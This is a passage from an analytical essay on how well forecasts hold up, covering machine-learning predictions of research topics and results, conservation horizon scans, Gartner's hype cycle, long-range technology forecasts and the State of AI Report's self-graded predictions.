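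The test also differs from an issue forecast. The most connected "concepts" include "real world", "experimental result" and "large scale", and a first paper combining one of those with something else is hardly a new research direction. Krenn and colleagues mention predicting the fastest-growing links, which is closer to spotting a trend, only as an interesting alternative task. They also drew up the list of concepts from all the papers, including those published after the forecast date. A forecaster in 2018 could not have listed concepts that researchers had yet to name, and those are often the most worth knowing about.

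### A high score on a rare event

Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, predicted which new combinations of concepts would be heavily cited. They used 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics, not AI. They trained a neural network on pairs of concepts that were unlinked in 2016, using the pairs' citations by 2019, then tested it on 10 million pairs that were unlinked in 2019, using their citations by 2022. The network identified pairs that gathered at least 100 citations with an AUC of 0.948. One of its 141 features, a measure of the overlap between the concepts already linked to each member of the pair, reached 0.888 on its own.

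An AUC of 0.94 or 0.95 looks close to perfect, but it ignores how rare the event is. For pairs with at least ten citations, where the AUC was 0.94, Gu and Krenn report that a cut-off that catches 83% of the successes also wrongly flags 10% of the failures. The 10 million pairs averaged 0.029 citations each, or 290,000 in total, so at most 29,000 of them can have had ten or more. Applying the two rates to that most favourable case gives:

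Successes flagged: 0.83 × 29,000 ≈ 24,000  
Failures flagged: 0.10 × 9,971,000 ≈ 997,000  
Share of flagged pairs that succeed: 24,000 ÷ 1,021,000 ≈ 2.4%

So at least 97 of every 100 flagged pairs would be false alarms. The list would still contain about eight times as many successes as a random list of the same length, and the very top of the ranking is much better, with the highest-predicted pairs gathering over a thousand times the average number of citations. In Krenn and colleagues' test on AI concepts, 1% to 3% of the unlinked pairs became linked. If 2% became linked and the same two rates applied, about one in seven flagged pairs would be correct.

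In a second test, Gu and Krenn took only pairs that did get linked and had the network separate those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer. The AUC dropped to about 0.67, although leaving out the pairs in between should have made the task easier. Much of the earlier high score therefore came from predicting which pairs anyone would work on at all. When they ranked all the pairs still unlinked in January 2023, the top pair was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell", which they call a very high-risk bet.

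Citations measure attention, so both of Gu and Krenn's tests are about forecasting which issues become prominent, not how they are settled. A heavily cited combination may have produced a wrong result, and many correct results go uncited.

### Picking the true result

Predicting what an experiment will find is an outcome forecast. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, each paired with a version that reported a different but plausible finding. Language models and 171 neuroscientists had to pick the real one. A model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, meaning the text it predicted better.

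The models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the neuroscientists 63.4%. The neuroscientists' accuracy rose only to 66.2% when counting just the answers from people whose self-rated expertise on an item was in the top fifth. Both groups were right more often when they were more confident, so their confidence helps show which forecasts to rely on. The correlation between which items models and humans found hard was only 0.15, so a team of both might do better than either alone.

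There was no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. They did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early papers had more time to leak into the training data. When Luo and colleagues showed them only the sentences with the findings, accuracy fell sharply, so the models were also using the background and methods. But scientists write abstracts after they know the result and may describe the background in a way that leads up to it, which would give the models a clue that someone forecasting before the experiment would not have. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at this test, so a high score does not require reading in anything like the way a neuroscientist does.

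*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on AI research. Each question described two methods for the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper that compared them. These questions are narrower than the benchmark questions in surveys, which usually ask what score will be reached by a given date. All 1,585 test questions included at least one method published after the models' training data ended.

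GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored 51.9% even with a tool that found and summarised earlier papers. It scored 77.0% after Wen and colleagues trained it further on 6,000 older comparisons. They counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two methods. Random guessing would therefore have scored 25% rather than 50%, so before the extra training the model may have been a little better at predicting than its score suggests.

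Researchers rarely publish a new method that loses, so a model could score well by always picking the newer method. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older method had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods also had little effect on the model's predictions. In a cleaner test, on 35 research ideas that had never been published, the model scored 63.6%.

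The comparison with people is weaker evidence. Twenty-five researchers, five for each topic, judged 45 of the questions. Their majority vote was right on 22 (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). The best researchers on each topic, chosen with hindsight, got 27 right in total. The 77.0% on 1,585 questions is clearly different from chance, but neither the majority vote's score nor the system's score on these 45 is, because someone tossing a coin would get between 16 and 29 right about 95% of the time.

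Two papers from 2026 also suggest that models forecast research results better when they can learn from past ones. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on past leaderboard results matched or beat the leading general-purpose models at choosing the more successful of two ideas, though only in language processing. In October, *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew on more than 2,600 records of experiments on training and running AI models, which used over 171,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. Giving a model knowledge from earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between its predicted order of untried changes and their true order by 0.27. When models chose which experiments to run on a fixed budget, the best improvement they found was 15.8% larger with knowledge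 from the same setting and 11.6% larger with knowledge from other settings. Across 13 language models, adding this knowledge could help more than switching to a different model or letting it reason for longer.

If that holds for other outcomes, good forecasters of results will be those with long records of similar cases. AI researchers produce thousands of such records, but there are far fewer AI laws.

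### Where the scores can be compared

AUC and accuracy on two-way questions are on the same scale, because both give the chance of choosing correctly between one right option and one wrong one. The two measures differ in how plausible the wrong option is.

| Test | The wrong option | Right choices per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Krenn and colleagues: new links between AI concepts | A random pair that stayed unlinked | up to 93 |
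| Gu and Krenn: pairs with 100 or more citations | A random pair with fewer | 95 |
| Gu and Krenn: the same, linked pairs only | A linked pair with five or fewer | 67 |
| Cheng and colleagues: photos that double | A photo that doesn't double | 88 |
| Luo and colleagues: neuroscience findings | The same abstract with a plausible false finding | 81 (experts 63) |
| Wen and colleagues: AI methods | A rival method from the same paper | 77 (experts 49, on 45 questions) |

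The topic scores in the first two rows are higher than the result scores in the last two, but the topic tests seem to have been easier. Most random pairs of concepts are unrelated, so rejecting one takes little insight, whereas Luo and colleagues wrote their false findings to be believable. The third row is the fairest comparison with the result scores, because both of its pairs had already interested at least one researcher. Its topic score is below the models' scores for results and close to the neuroscientists' 63. Even this comparison is loose, because the fields differ and Gu and Krenn's network had only counts of links and citations, while the language models could read descriptions of the experiments.

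To compare accuracy with R², suppose a forecaster is right on a share a of two-way questions and states that same probability every time. The Brier score is then a(1 − a), compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%, so the share of the error removed is (2a − 1)². This share is 39% for the models in neuroscience, 35% for the Facebook photos and 29% for the AI methods, but only 7% for the neuroscientists. Martin and colleagues' R² of 42% to 48% is higher than all of these, although they predicted before the first repost, because much of the variation in reposts comes from the gap between celebrities and everyone else, which is easy to foresee. Cheng and colleagues' doubling question excludes such easy cases by design.

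The AUC scores for topics can't be converted in this way because a ranking contains no probabilities. The 0.27 from 2026 can't be converted either, because it is an improvement in a correlation rather than a level of accuracy.

The tests of predicting results also don't require forecasters to judge whether a question will be settled, as most outcome forecasts do. Every question was about an experiment that had already been run, and one of its two answers was correct. Someone forecasting a chatbot law has to judge whether legislators will reach a decision at all and, if they do, which of many possible texts they will pass.

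## Horizon scans and technology trend lists checked years later

Researchers who test predictions of popularity or research topics usually look ahead weeks or a few years, and software does most of the predicting. Analysts who publish lists of coming AI issues rely more on talking to people and debating what they hear. Their lists for 2026 can't be checked against the world of 2036 yet, but conservation has older lists of this kind. Since 2009, a group of conservation scientists has run an annual horizon scan, in which experts list little-known issues they expect to matter later. The organisers graded their first list ten years later.

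### Fifteen conservation issues

The conservation horizon scans began after the field missed a problem with biofuels. President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce them in his 2006 State of the Union address, and the European Union followed with similar measures. Conservationists had not discussed the environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. In *Conservation issues on the horizon*, Sutherland and Ockendon recall thinking that the field could have foreseen the problem if anyone had been looking.

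*A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, by Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, describes how 23 people chose the first list. Each proposed one to four issues, 61 in total, and everyone then scored every issue from 1 to 10. A 10 meant that the issue was poorly known and potentially important, and a 1 meant that it was either well known, or obscure and fairly unimportant. The 35 issues with the best scores went forward, along with six more that participants chose to keep. At a meeting in Cambridge in September 2009, two people critically assessed each issue, everyone scored them again, and the 15 with the highest mean scores made the list. After some emails, the group replaced one of these with the next-ranked issue.

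Six of the 15 were about technology: synthetic meat, artificial life, nanosilver in wastewater, mobile phones as environmental sensors, biochar (charcoal dug into soil to store carbon) and particles sprayed into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Six were about nature: microplastics, oceans losing oxygen, bacteria that had stopped removing nitrogen from estuaries, volcanoes under melting ice, species crossing a warmer Arctic, and lionfish invading the Caribbean. The other three were moving species to new habitats, foreign purchases of farmland, and the side effects of a UN scheme to protect forests.

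In *Ten years on* (2019), Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues assessed how each of the 15 issues had developed in the scientific literature and the news media. Five (33%), including microplastics, synthetic meat and mobile sensing, appeared to have had widespread salience and effects. Six had moderate effects, bringing the share with at least moderate effects to 11 of 15 (73%). One had low effects and three had not emerged. These shares are rough because there were so few issues. If the issues were independent, 11 out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 89%, and 5 out of 15 with one from 15% to 58%.

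The top grade combines attention and effects, but an issue can attract attention without having the expected effects. In 2009, estimates of the cost of synthetic meat ran from $10,000 to $100,000 a kilogram, and there was a $1 million prize for the first tasty lab-grown chicken on public sale by the end of June 2012. Singapore approved the first sale of lab-grown meat, a chicken product, in December 2020. Synthetic meat has drawn a great deal of attention, so it did well as a forecast of which issues would become prominent. But Sutherland and colleagues listed it because factories might replace pasture and reduce pressure on fish stocks. Cultivated meat is still a negligible share of what people eat, so a grader looking only at land use would have given it a much lower mark.

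Later accounts are more favorable than the review. Sutherland and Ockendon wrote that "almost all" of the issues had become more important, though by the review's count four of the 15 had low effects or none. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* repeats the 2019 figures without a second check and describes the top five as "major global issues".

### What the review can't tell

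A 73% success rate means little unless we know how often such issues succeed anyway. The review does not make the natural comparison, which is with the 46 issues that the group proposed in 2009 but did not pick. If 34 of those (74%) had also gone on to have at least moderate effects, the scoring and discussion would have added nothing. If only 12 had (26%), a picked issue would have been nearly three times as likely to matter as a discarded one. A fair comparison would also need to exclude discarded issues that scored badly because they were already well known. That looks feasible, since participants in 2009 recorded whether they had heard of each issue.

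There is also no list of issues that became important without anyone picking them, as biofuels did. A scan can have a good success rate and still miss most of what happens. If 25 little-known conservation issues took off during the decade and the 2009 list had five of them, the scan caught a fifth. Anyone listing the issues that took off would have to do so without looking at the scan, because the issues it named would come to mind more easily.

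The grades have the same problem, because people who had run the scans judged their own picks. They did admit to three complete failures, which counts in their favour. But "moderate" is open to interpretation, and if independent graders had moved three of the six moderate issues down one grade, the success rate would have fallen from 73% to 53%.

Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues also looked at 12 conservation organisations and found that awareness of the issues and involvement in them had increased for most since 2009. I would expect this of nearly any list chosen the same way.

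The group picked issues because few people had heard of them, so awareness had little room to fall. The later check is better evidence for the narrower point that conservation organisations took up a subject when awareness of it rose.

### How the group chooses now

The method has changed. *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2015* (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues) and *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2025) describe two later versions.

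| | Scan for 2010 | Scan for 2015 | Scan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 18 | 26 |
| Issues proposed | 61 | 83 | 96 |
| Scoring scale | 1 to 10 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Issues discussed | 41 | 36 | 35 |
| Final choice | Highest mean score | Highest mean rank | Highest median rank |

The switch to medians limits the influence of one enthusiast. If five people score an issue 3, 3, 3, 3 and 10, its mean is 4.4, so it ranks above an issue that all five score 4. Its median is 3, so under the newer rule it ranks below that issue.

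For the 2026 scan, participants consulted an estimated 700 people. Removing six proposals that were out of scope and merging two pairs of duplicates left 88 issues. Participants scored these privately. Each participant received the list in one of three orders, because people tire and score later items less carefully. Before the workshop, each participant looked into four or five issues that they had not proposed.

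The group also drops issues that are too familiar. In 2026 it set aside three that more than 55% of participants had heard of, though participants could argue for bringing one back. The six out-of-scope proposals were about cuts and shifts in government funding, which the authors considered important but already happening and widely discussed. A scan therefore leaves out subjects that are already prominent, which are the easiest to forecast. An AI scan with the same rule would have left out chatbots and children in 2026.

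This also means that 73% is not comparable to the hit rate of an ordinary list of next year's top issues. Sutherland and Ockendon say that a good issue balances novelty against a realistic chance of becoming significant, and that specific issues such as the lionfish invasion do better than vague ones. A scan in which all 15 issues became significant would probably have been too cautious.

### Superintelligence and Arctic fish

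The 2026 paper also looks back at six issues from the scan for 2016. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues single out one of them, artificial superintelligence, as having developed rapidly. They point out that conservationists now use AI to identify species, process images and sound recordings, and draw maps, and that three of the new issues build on AI. These uses fall far short of superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The scanners were right that AI would matter much more to conservation. Whether their forecast counts as correct depends on whether it was about AI in general or superintelligence specifically, and nobody wrote down criteria for judging it in 2016.

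Warnings are also hard to score when they may have helped prevent the outcome they describe. The 2016 scanners worried that melting ice would open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing fleets. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bars such fishing for at least 16 years. An outcome forecast of widespread unregulated fishing would have failed, while an issue forecast that governments would take the problem seriously would have succeeded. If the warning contributed to the agreement, it was useful because it helped prevent the fishing.

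Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues say that nobody can determine whether a scan affected an issue's development. According to the 2015 scan, the choice of issues probably coincides with rising awareness rather than causing it, though the scan also pointed to policies that followed. The scan for 2010 listed nanosilver, and a European Commission scientific committee published an opinion on its risks in 2014. The scan for 2011 listed nitrogen trifluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2013 it joined the gases that companies should report under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. In both cases other people were already studying the substance.

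Expert endorsement of a question doesn't guarantee that researchers will work on it. In *Ten‐year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues revisited questions that conservation scientists had listed in 2008. They used a questionnaire to judge how relevant each question was and counted review publications to estimate how much work it had attracted. Some questions that respondents considered highly relevant, including several on freshwater ecosystems, had drawn relatively few reviews. The 2008 list was a set of priorities and not a forecast, but anyone who had used it to predict what researchers would work on would have been wrong about those questions.

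Horizon scanners resist being judged on accuracy. The 2010 paper states that horizon scanning does not aim to predict the future, and Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) describes its purpose as preparedness. That aim is reasonable, but an organisation that prepares for 15 issues has less time for other work, so it still matters how many of those issues arise.

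### Gartner's hype cycle

Since 1995, technology companies have had a closer equivalent of an annual AI trend list in the hype cycle, a chart published by the consultancy Gartner. The chart places emerging technologies on a single curve. Expectations rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb gradually to a plateau where the technology is in ordinary productive use. Gartner says that technologies often take three to five years to move through the cycle and that some drop out before the plateau.

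A dot near the peak of Gartner's hype cycle is an issue forecast, since it implies that enthusiasm will soon fall and later recover. Gartner also estimates how many years each technology needs to reach the plateau, which is an outcome forecast. In August 2023 it put generative AI at the peak and expected transformational benefits within two to five years. The curve resembles Downs's issue-attention cycle, except that enthusiasm is supposed to recover instead of ending in limbo.

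Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, found no useful review of Gartner's past Hype Cycle charts, so he did one himself. His article, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), begins with the 1995 chart. One technology on it, object-oriented programming, became so common that people stopped noticing it. Another, emergent computing, disappeared from view. Gartner was right that speech recognition was important, but its chart showed the technology as nearly mature decades too early.

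Mullany counted more than 200 technologies across all the charts. More than 50 appeared for a single year and never returned. Only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, appeared early and then moved along the curve more or less as drawn, so the full forecast was right for a few per cent of them. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, published by Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, concluded that the predictions had held up "Not that well." The test was severe, because a technology had to appear early, rise, fall and recover in the right order. Mullany was also the only judge, and some technologies may have left the chart because Gartner renamed them or needed the space.

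Mullany concluded that the median technology doesn't follow the hype cycle and that people believe it does because they remember the survivors. Suppose 100 technologies reach the peak and then slump, and only 40 recover. Someone who later looks at the technologies in use will see only those 40, so recovery will seem certain, but a forecaster during the slump should have put the chance of recovery at 40%.

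David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrency promoters, makes the same complaint about people who cite the cycle as proof that a failing technology will bounce back. He also points out that smartphones first appeared on the chart in 2006, already on the upward slope, without having gone through the peak. The 2019 conservation review cannot show this kind of miss, but the charts for successive years can, because a technology that first appears halfway along the curve was missing from the earlier lists.

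Academic studies of the hype cycle give less precise results. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies with its reports. They recommended keeping the idea of hype but not necessarily the cycle. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, found that most studies had done little more than confirm that hype occurs. They also note that the vertical axis sometimes stands for expectations and sometimes for visibility, and that researchers have used patents, media coverage or internet searches as proxies. These proxies can peak in different years, so a forecast that a technology is "at the peak" can't be marked wrong unless the forecaster specifies the measure.

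### Naming a technology and dating it

The difference between forecasting what will happen and forecasting when is clearer in longer-range forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. Richard Albright found in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) that fewer than half had arrived by the end of the century. About 80% of those in computing and communications had arrived, compared with less than 50% in every other field.

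"Very likely" was therefore far too confident. If it meant 90%, and 45 of the 100 came true, the average Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than always answering 50%. Albright attributed the better results in computing to steady, long-running improvements in the underlying technology, which forecasters could extrapolate. His rule counts an innovation that arrives in 2010 as a miss, so the list was better at identifying future technologies than the overall figure implies.

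*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) concluded that experts are better at judging whether something will happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, are better at predicting when. Forecasts that drew on expert opinion had the largest number of predicted events that actually happened, and quantitative forecasts had the most accurate timing. Shorter forecasts were more accurate than longer ones. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, contrary to the common belief that technology forecasters are always too optimistic.

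One reason for caution is that a predicted event has more chances to happen the longer a grader waits. Experts who name plausible technologies without firm dates will eventually be right about many of them. A trend line gives a date but needs years of data, which most technologies on a horizon scan don't have.

*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports more encouraging results. Experts checked forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 against the open literature. The forecasts were fairly accurate overall, and significantly more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those meant to have physical effects. Albright found the same pattern with different forecasters and a different period. This gives some reason to expect forecasts of AI capabilities to be more accurate than forecasts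 of, say, new materials, although both studies covered only whether a technology would exist, not whether the public or legislators would care about it.

*MIT Technology Review*'s annual list of ten breakthrough technologies shows how much a hit rate depends on the grading rule. The 2013 list included deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's AI and about as good a pick as any list has made. It also included Baxter, a factory robot whose maker closed in 2018. The Baxter pick failed if graded on the robot itself, but if graded on cheap robots that work beside people, the magazine identified a real trend and chose the wrong product. The editors were also choosing technologies that had already shown results, which is closer to predicting that something already spreading will spread further than to spotting it before it starts. Deep learning's success is little evidence about the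 quality of the other nine picks or of the lists for other years.

### Eurasia Group's AI risks

Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, publishes ten "Top Risks" every January. Like the conservation scanners, it reviews its own list, but after only one year, when readers still remember what happened. Its entries are paragraphs of argument without probabilities, whereas the predictions in the *State of AI Report* are specific enough to grade one by one.

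AI has been on the list four years running. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, the firm ranked "Weapons of Mass Disruption" third, warning that advances in AI would erode social trust, empower demagogues and authoritarians, and disrupt business and markets. It was clearly right that AI would become a prominent issue, since governments and newspapers spent much of 2023 on it. Whether the predicted damage occurred is harder to judge, because the firm gave no measure of trust or disruption.

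"Ungoverned AI", ranked fourth on the 2024 list, was a forecast that efforts to regulate AI would falter and companies would remain largely unconstrained. That year the EU's AI Act became law, while the US Congress passed no broad AI law and California's governor vetoed the most prominent state bill on the safety of large models. The forecast could be judged right for the United States but at least half wrong for Europe.

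Eurasia Group's list of top risks for 2025 ranked "AI Unbound" eighth, predicting lighter regulation and weaker international cooperation. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January, and in February the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The forecast did well on the direction of US national policy and diplomacy but poorly on the states, where legislators considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year.

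The fall from third place to eighth happened while AI was getting more attention, so the ranking reflects how dangerous the firm thinks a subject will be that year, not how much attention it will get. After 2023, a forecast of no change would also have put AI somewhere on the list, so only the particular worry chosen each year could have added information. The 2026 entry, "AI Eats Its Users", was again in eighth place and was about AI companies under pressure for revenue copying the business models of social media. That is close to the complaints that led legislators to act on companion chatbots, but a reader in January would not have learned from it that 14 states would have laws on them by July.

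## Graded year-ahead predictions about AI

The State of AI Report, an annual slide deck on AI research, business and politics, ends with about ten one-sentence predictions for the next twelve months. Nathan Benaich, a venture investor, has led the report since 2018. In the following edition, he and his collaborators grade each prediction as a hit, partial or miss and give a one-line reason.

By October 2026, the State of AI Report (2026) had graded 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. A partial was right in direction but failed one of its conditions, such as the size of a deal or the company involved. The success rate is 48% if only hits count, or 57% if a partial counts as half.

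Most of the 69 predictions are outcome forecasts about a deal, a benchmark result or a government decision. Only one is mainly about attention. In 2018 the team predicted that deep learning would continue to "dominate the discussion" without major alternatives appearing. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), the team's scorecard, grades this as partial: "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this." The team had not specified whose discussion it meant or how to measure dominance. Several other forecasts combine a claim about attention with a claim about an outcome, and judging the two halves separately allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of forecast.

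### Investors marking their own work

Benaich runs Air Street Capital, which invests $500,000 to $10 million at a time in AI companies. Ian Hogarth co-wrote the first five editions, according to Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* reference page. The people who grade the forecasts also wrote them, and Benaich earns money when the field does well. In *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) discloses several of his investments, including Wayve and Odyssey, while praising progress in their fields.

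Two outside commentators found the grading strict. The team gave its 2024 forecasts five out of ten, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called tough but fair in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher quoted in the same post, thought the team could have claimed seven or eight.

However, some of the older hits were graded generously. In 2021 the team predicted that a small model would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with a tenth of the parameters. It counted as a hit a model that reached 89.53% against a record of 90.88%, with about a fifth of the parameters, so both conditions failed. In 2023 it predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the main US chart or Spotify's top hits of 2024. The scorecard counts this as a hit because one song had "already" done this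 and another had reached number 27 in Germany. The team also predicted in 2023 that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. According to the scorecard, the 2024 deck broadened this to "acquires or builds", although the team says it never edits a forecast after publication.

The team also relaxed a rule for one of its 2025 forecasts, that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. While the cases were pending, the team wrote in *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* that "the miss is ours" if the lawsuits never reached the Court in time, but that lower-court injunctions might justify a partial grade. The team gave the forecast a partial, though the published reason mentions neither an injunction nor a Supreme Court ruling.

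If the three generously graded hits were counted as misses, the strict hit rate would fall from 48% to 43%. If the 2024 forecasts had received the most lenient score that Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested, it would rise to 52%. The rate is close to half in both cases, so the grading affects the overall score less than it affects comparisons between small groups of forecasts.

### Topics with four forecasts each

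The State of AI Report breaks down its results by topic only for forecasts made from 2018 to 2024. The last column below adds the ten from 2025, using the topic labels and grades on the scorecard.

| Topic | Forecasts, 2018–2024 | Hits / partials / misses | Score with half credit | Score including 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 7 / 1 / 2 | 75% | 68% |
| Policy | 6 | 3 / 2 / 1 | 67% | 64% |
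| Biology | 3 | 2 / 0 / 1 | 67% | 67% |
| Safety | 3 | 2 / 0 / 1 | 67% | 63% |
| Media | 3 | 2 / 0 / 1 | 67% | 50% |
| Research | 16 | 9 / 2 / 5 | 63% | 64% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 / 1 / 4 | 44% | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 1 / 1 / 2 | 38% | 43% |
| Investment | 4 | 1 / 1 / 2 | 38% | 38% |

Benaich's team concludes that it is better at predicting what the technology and its builders will do than what dealmakers and governments will do within a year. There are too few predictions to support much of this. Seven hits out of ten are compatible with a true hit rate of about 35% to 93%. The combined result for geopolitics and investment, two out of eight, is compatible with a rate of about 3% to 65%. If one geopolitics miss had been a hit, that topic's score would have been 63% instead of 38%.

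The topic labels also affect the result. The team filed a 2018 forecast about the US–China trade war under hardware and a 2025 forecast about American elections under geopolitics. Policy, the topic closest to what governments do, scored 67%, which doesn't fit the conclusion very well. One of the three policy hits was a forecast that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments.

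That was one of five forecasts in the record that mostly predicted that things would stay as they were. The others were that deep learning would stay dominant, self-driving cars would remain largely in development, Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia's challengers would not significantly weaken its position. Four of the five were hits and one was a partial. The strict hit rate for the other 64 forecasts is 45%. The team acknowledges that predicting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative, and it has mostly avoided doing so.

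### Ten forecasts in two halves

The table covers ten forecasts that state or clearly imply both a rise in attention and a particular result. The middle columns show separate judgments of these two predictions. The judgments are based mostly on the reasons on the scorecard and are not the team's own grades.

| Forecast | Issue part | Outcome part | Team's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018: chip access in the US–China trade war | Chips become a central subject of the dispute: not that year, but by 2022 | Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers becomes an explicit part of it: not that year | Miss |
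| 2019: AI governance | It becomes "a bigger topic": yes | A major AI company substantially changes how it is governed: no | Miss |
| 2022: money for AI alignment | More people become aware of AI risk: yes | Over $100 million goes to dedicated alignment organisations: yes, if Anthropic counts | Hit |
| 2022: biosafety-style rules for AI labs | Calls to regulate the labs grow: yes | An elected UK, US or EU politician backs such rules: no | Miss |
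| 2024: AI on personal devices | Momentum grows: yes | Strong research results from Apple cause it: no | Miss |
| 2025: "AI neutrality" | The idea attracts discussion: yes | Governments adopt it as a foreign policy doctrine: no | Miss |
| 2025: a film made with AI | It provokes a backlash: yes | It wins major audience praise: partly | Partial |
| 2025: AI attacks and collective security | AI risks reach the UN Security Council: yes | An attack triggers an emergency UN or NATO debate: no | Partial |
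| 2025: Trump's order on state AI laws | State AI laws become a national fight: yes | The order bans them and the Supreme Court strikes it down: no | Partial |
| 2025: opposition to data centres | It becomes a major campaign issue: yes | It sways the November 2026 elections: unresolved when graded | Partial |

Two of the issue verdicts rest on evidence from outside the scorecard. GovAI (2019), an AI governance research centre, described its field as growing rapidly that year, though it had an interest in saying so. Mowshowitz remarked that AI on personal devices was growing even without Apple's help.

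Nine of the ten issue parts came true on time, but only one outcome part did so in full. No outcome part did better than the issue part of the same prediction. On its face, this strongly supports the idea that issues are easier to forecast than outcomes.

The ten forecasts scored 30% with half credit, while the rest, which are mostly plain outcome forecasts, scored 62%. The ten scored lower partly because the issue has to rise and the predicted result has to follow. If an issue has a 90% chance of rising, and the predicted result then has a 30% chance of following, the whole forecast has a 27% chance. Mowshowitz compared one such prediction to a parlay, a bet that pays only if several things all happen. Benaich (2025) says in *State of AI Report 2025* that some forecasts "joined" a technical change to a political or market consequence, and that keeping every part makes the later grade a test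 of the actual claim.

Five of the ten 2025 forecasts joined two events in this way, and none of the five was a hit. They were the last four in the table and one that a retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from AI agents while advertising spending on such agents reached $5 billion.

### How much of the gap is wording

The ten issue parts specify no audience, measure or threshold, so one like "becomes a bigger topic" is very hard to get wrong. Most of the outcome parts specify an institution and an action.

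Several of the issues were also already prominent when the forecast was made. The Security Council had held its first high-level open debate on AI a few weeks earlier, in September 2025, according to *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*. The US Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Tucson's city council had rejected a large data centre in August. A forecast of no change would have got the issue part of all three predictions right.

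The evidence for two others is thin. "AI neutrality" passes because some people discussed it, and the evidence for the film backlash is one short film that won a festival's public vote and that the cinema chain AMC then declined to screen. Of the remaining four, two, both from October 2022, describe much the same development, the surge of concern about AI safety in 2023. This is probably the best issue forecast in the record because the team made it before ChatGPT came out, though the forecast about money mentioned growing awareness only as the reason for the investment.

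Whether the issue part of the data centre forecast came true depends on how strict the test is. The forecast was that "NIMBYism" (opposition to local building) would take the US by storm. Benaich points out that by March 2026, 71% of Americans told Gallup that they opposed an AI data centre in their area. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reported that opponents had blocked or delayed dozens of projects. But people can oppose a data centre without ranking the issue among the country's main problems. A forecast that dozens of projects would face local opposition would have succeeded, but a forecast that data centres would be a top-three issue for voters would have failed, judging by the April poll of congressional staff described earlier.

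The outcome parts also do much better when worded as loosely as the issue parts. Critics of data centres won primaries, the Security Council took up AI risks, an AI film won a public vote, and calls to regulate AI labs grew in 2023. Trump signed an order against state AI laws within two months of the forecast, although it directs government lawyers to sue the states and doesn't ban anything. Counting these five as successes would raise the outcome parts from one in ten to six in ten.

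The team made some of its forecasts less specific when it advertised them. Air Street Press' launch post, *The State of AI 2025* (2025), shortened the executive order forecast to "Trump bans state AI laws", omitting the Supreme Court, and the data centre forecast to "Datacenter NIMBYism hits US elections". The shorter data centre forecast came true, so readers who remember only that version will overestimate the team's accuracy. A later page, *The Calls We Got Right*, lists this forecast first but explains that its official grade was a partial.

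Precise wording doesn't always lower the score, though. Of the 69 forecasts, 21 set a numerical threshold, such as $1 billion spent on training a model or 100,000 developers using a type of tool. The count excludes one forecast that mentions the App Store's top 100 only as an example.

| | Forecasts | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a numerical threshold | 21 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 48% | 52% |
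| Without one | 48 | 23 | 11 | 14 | 48% | 59% |

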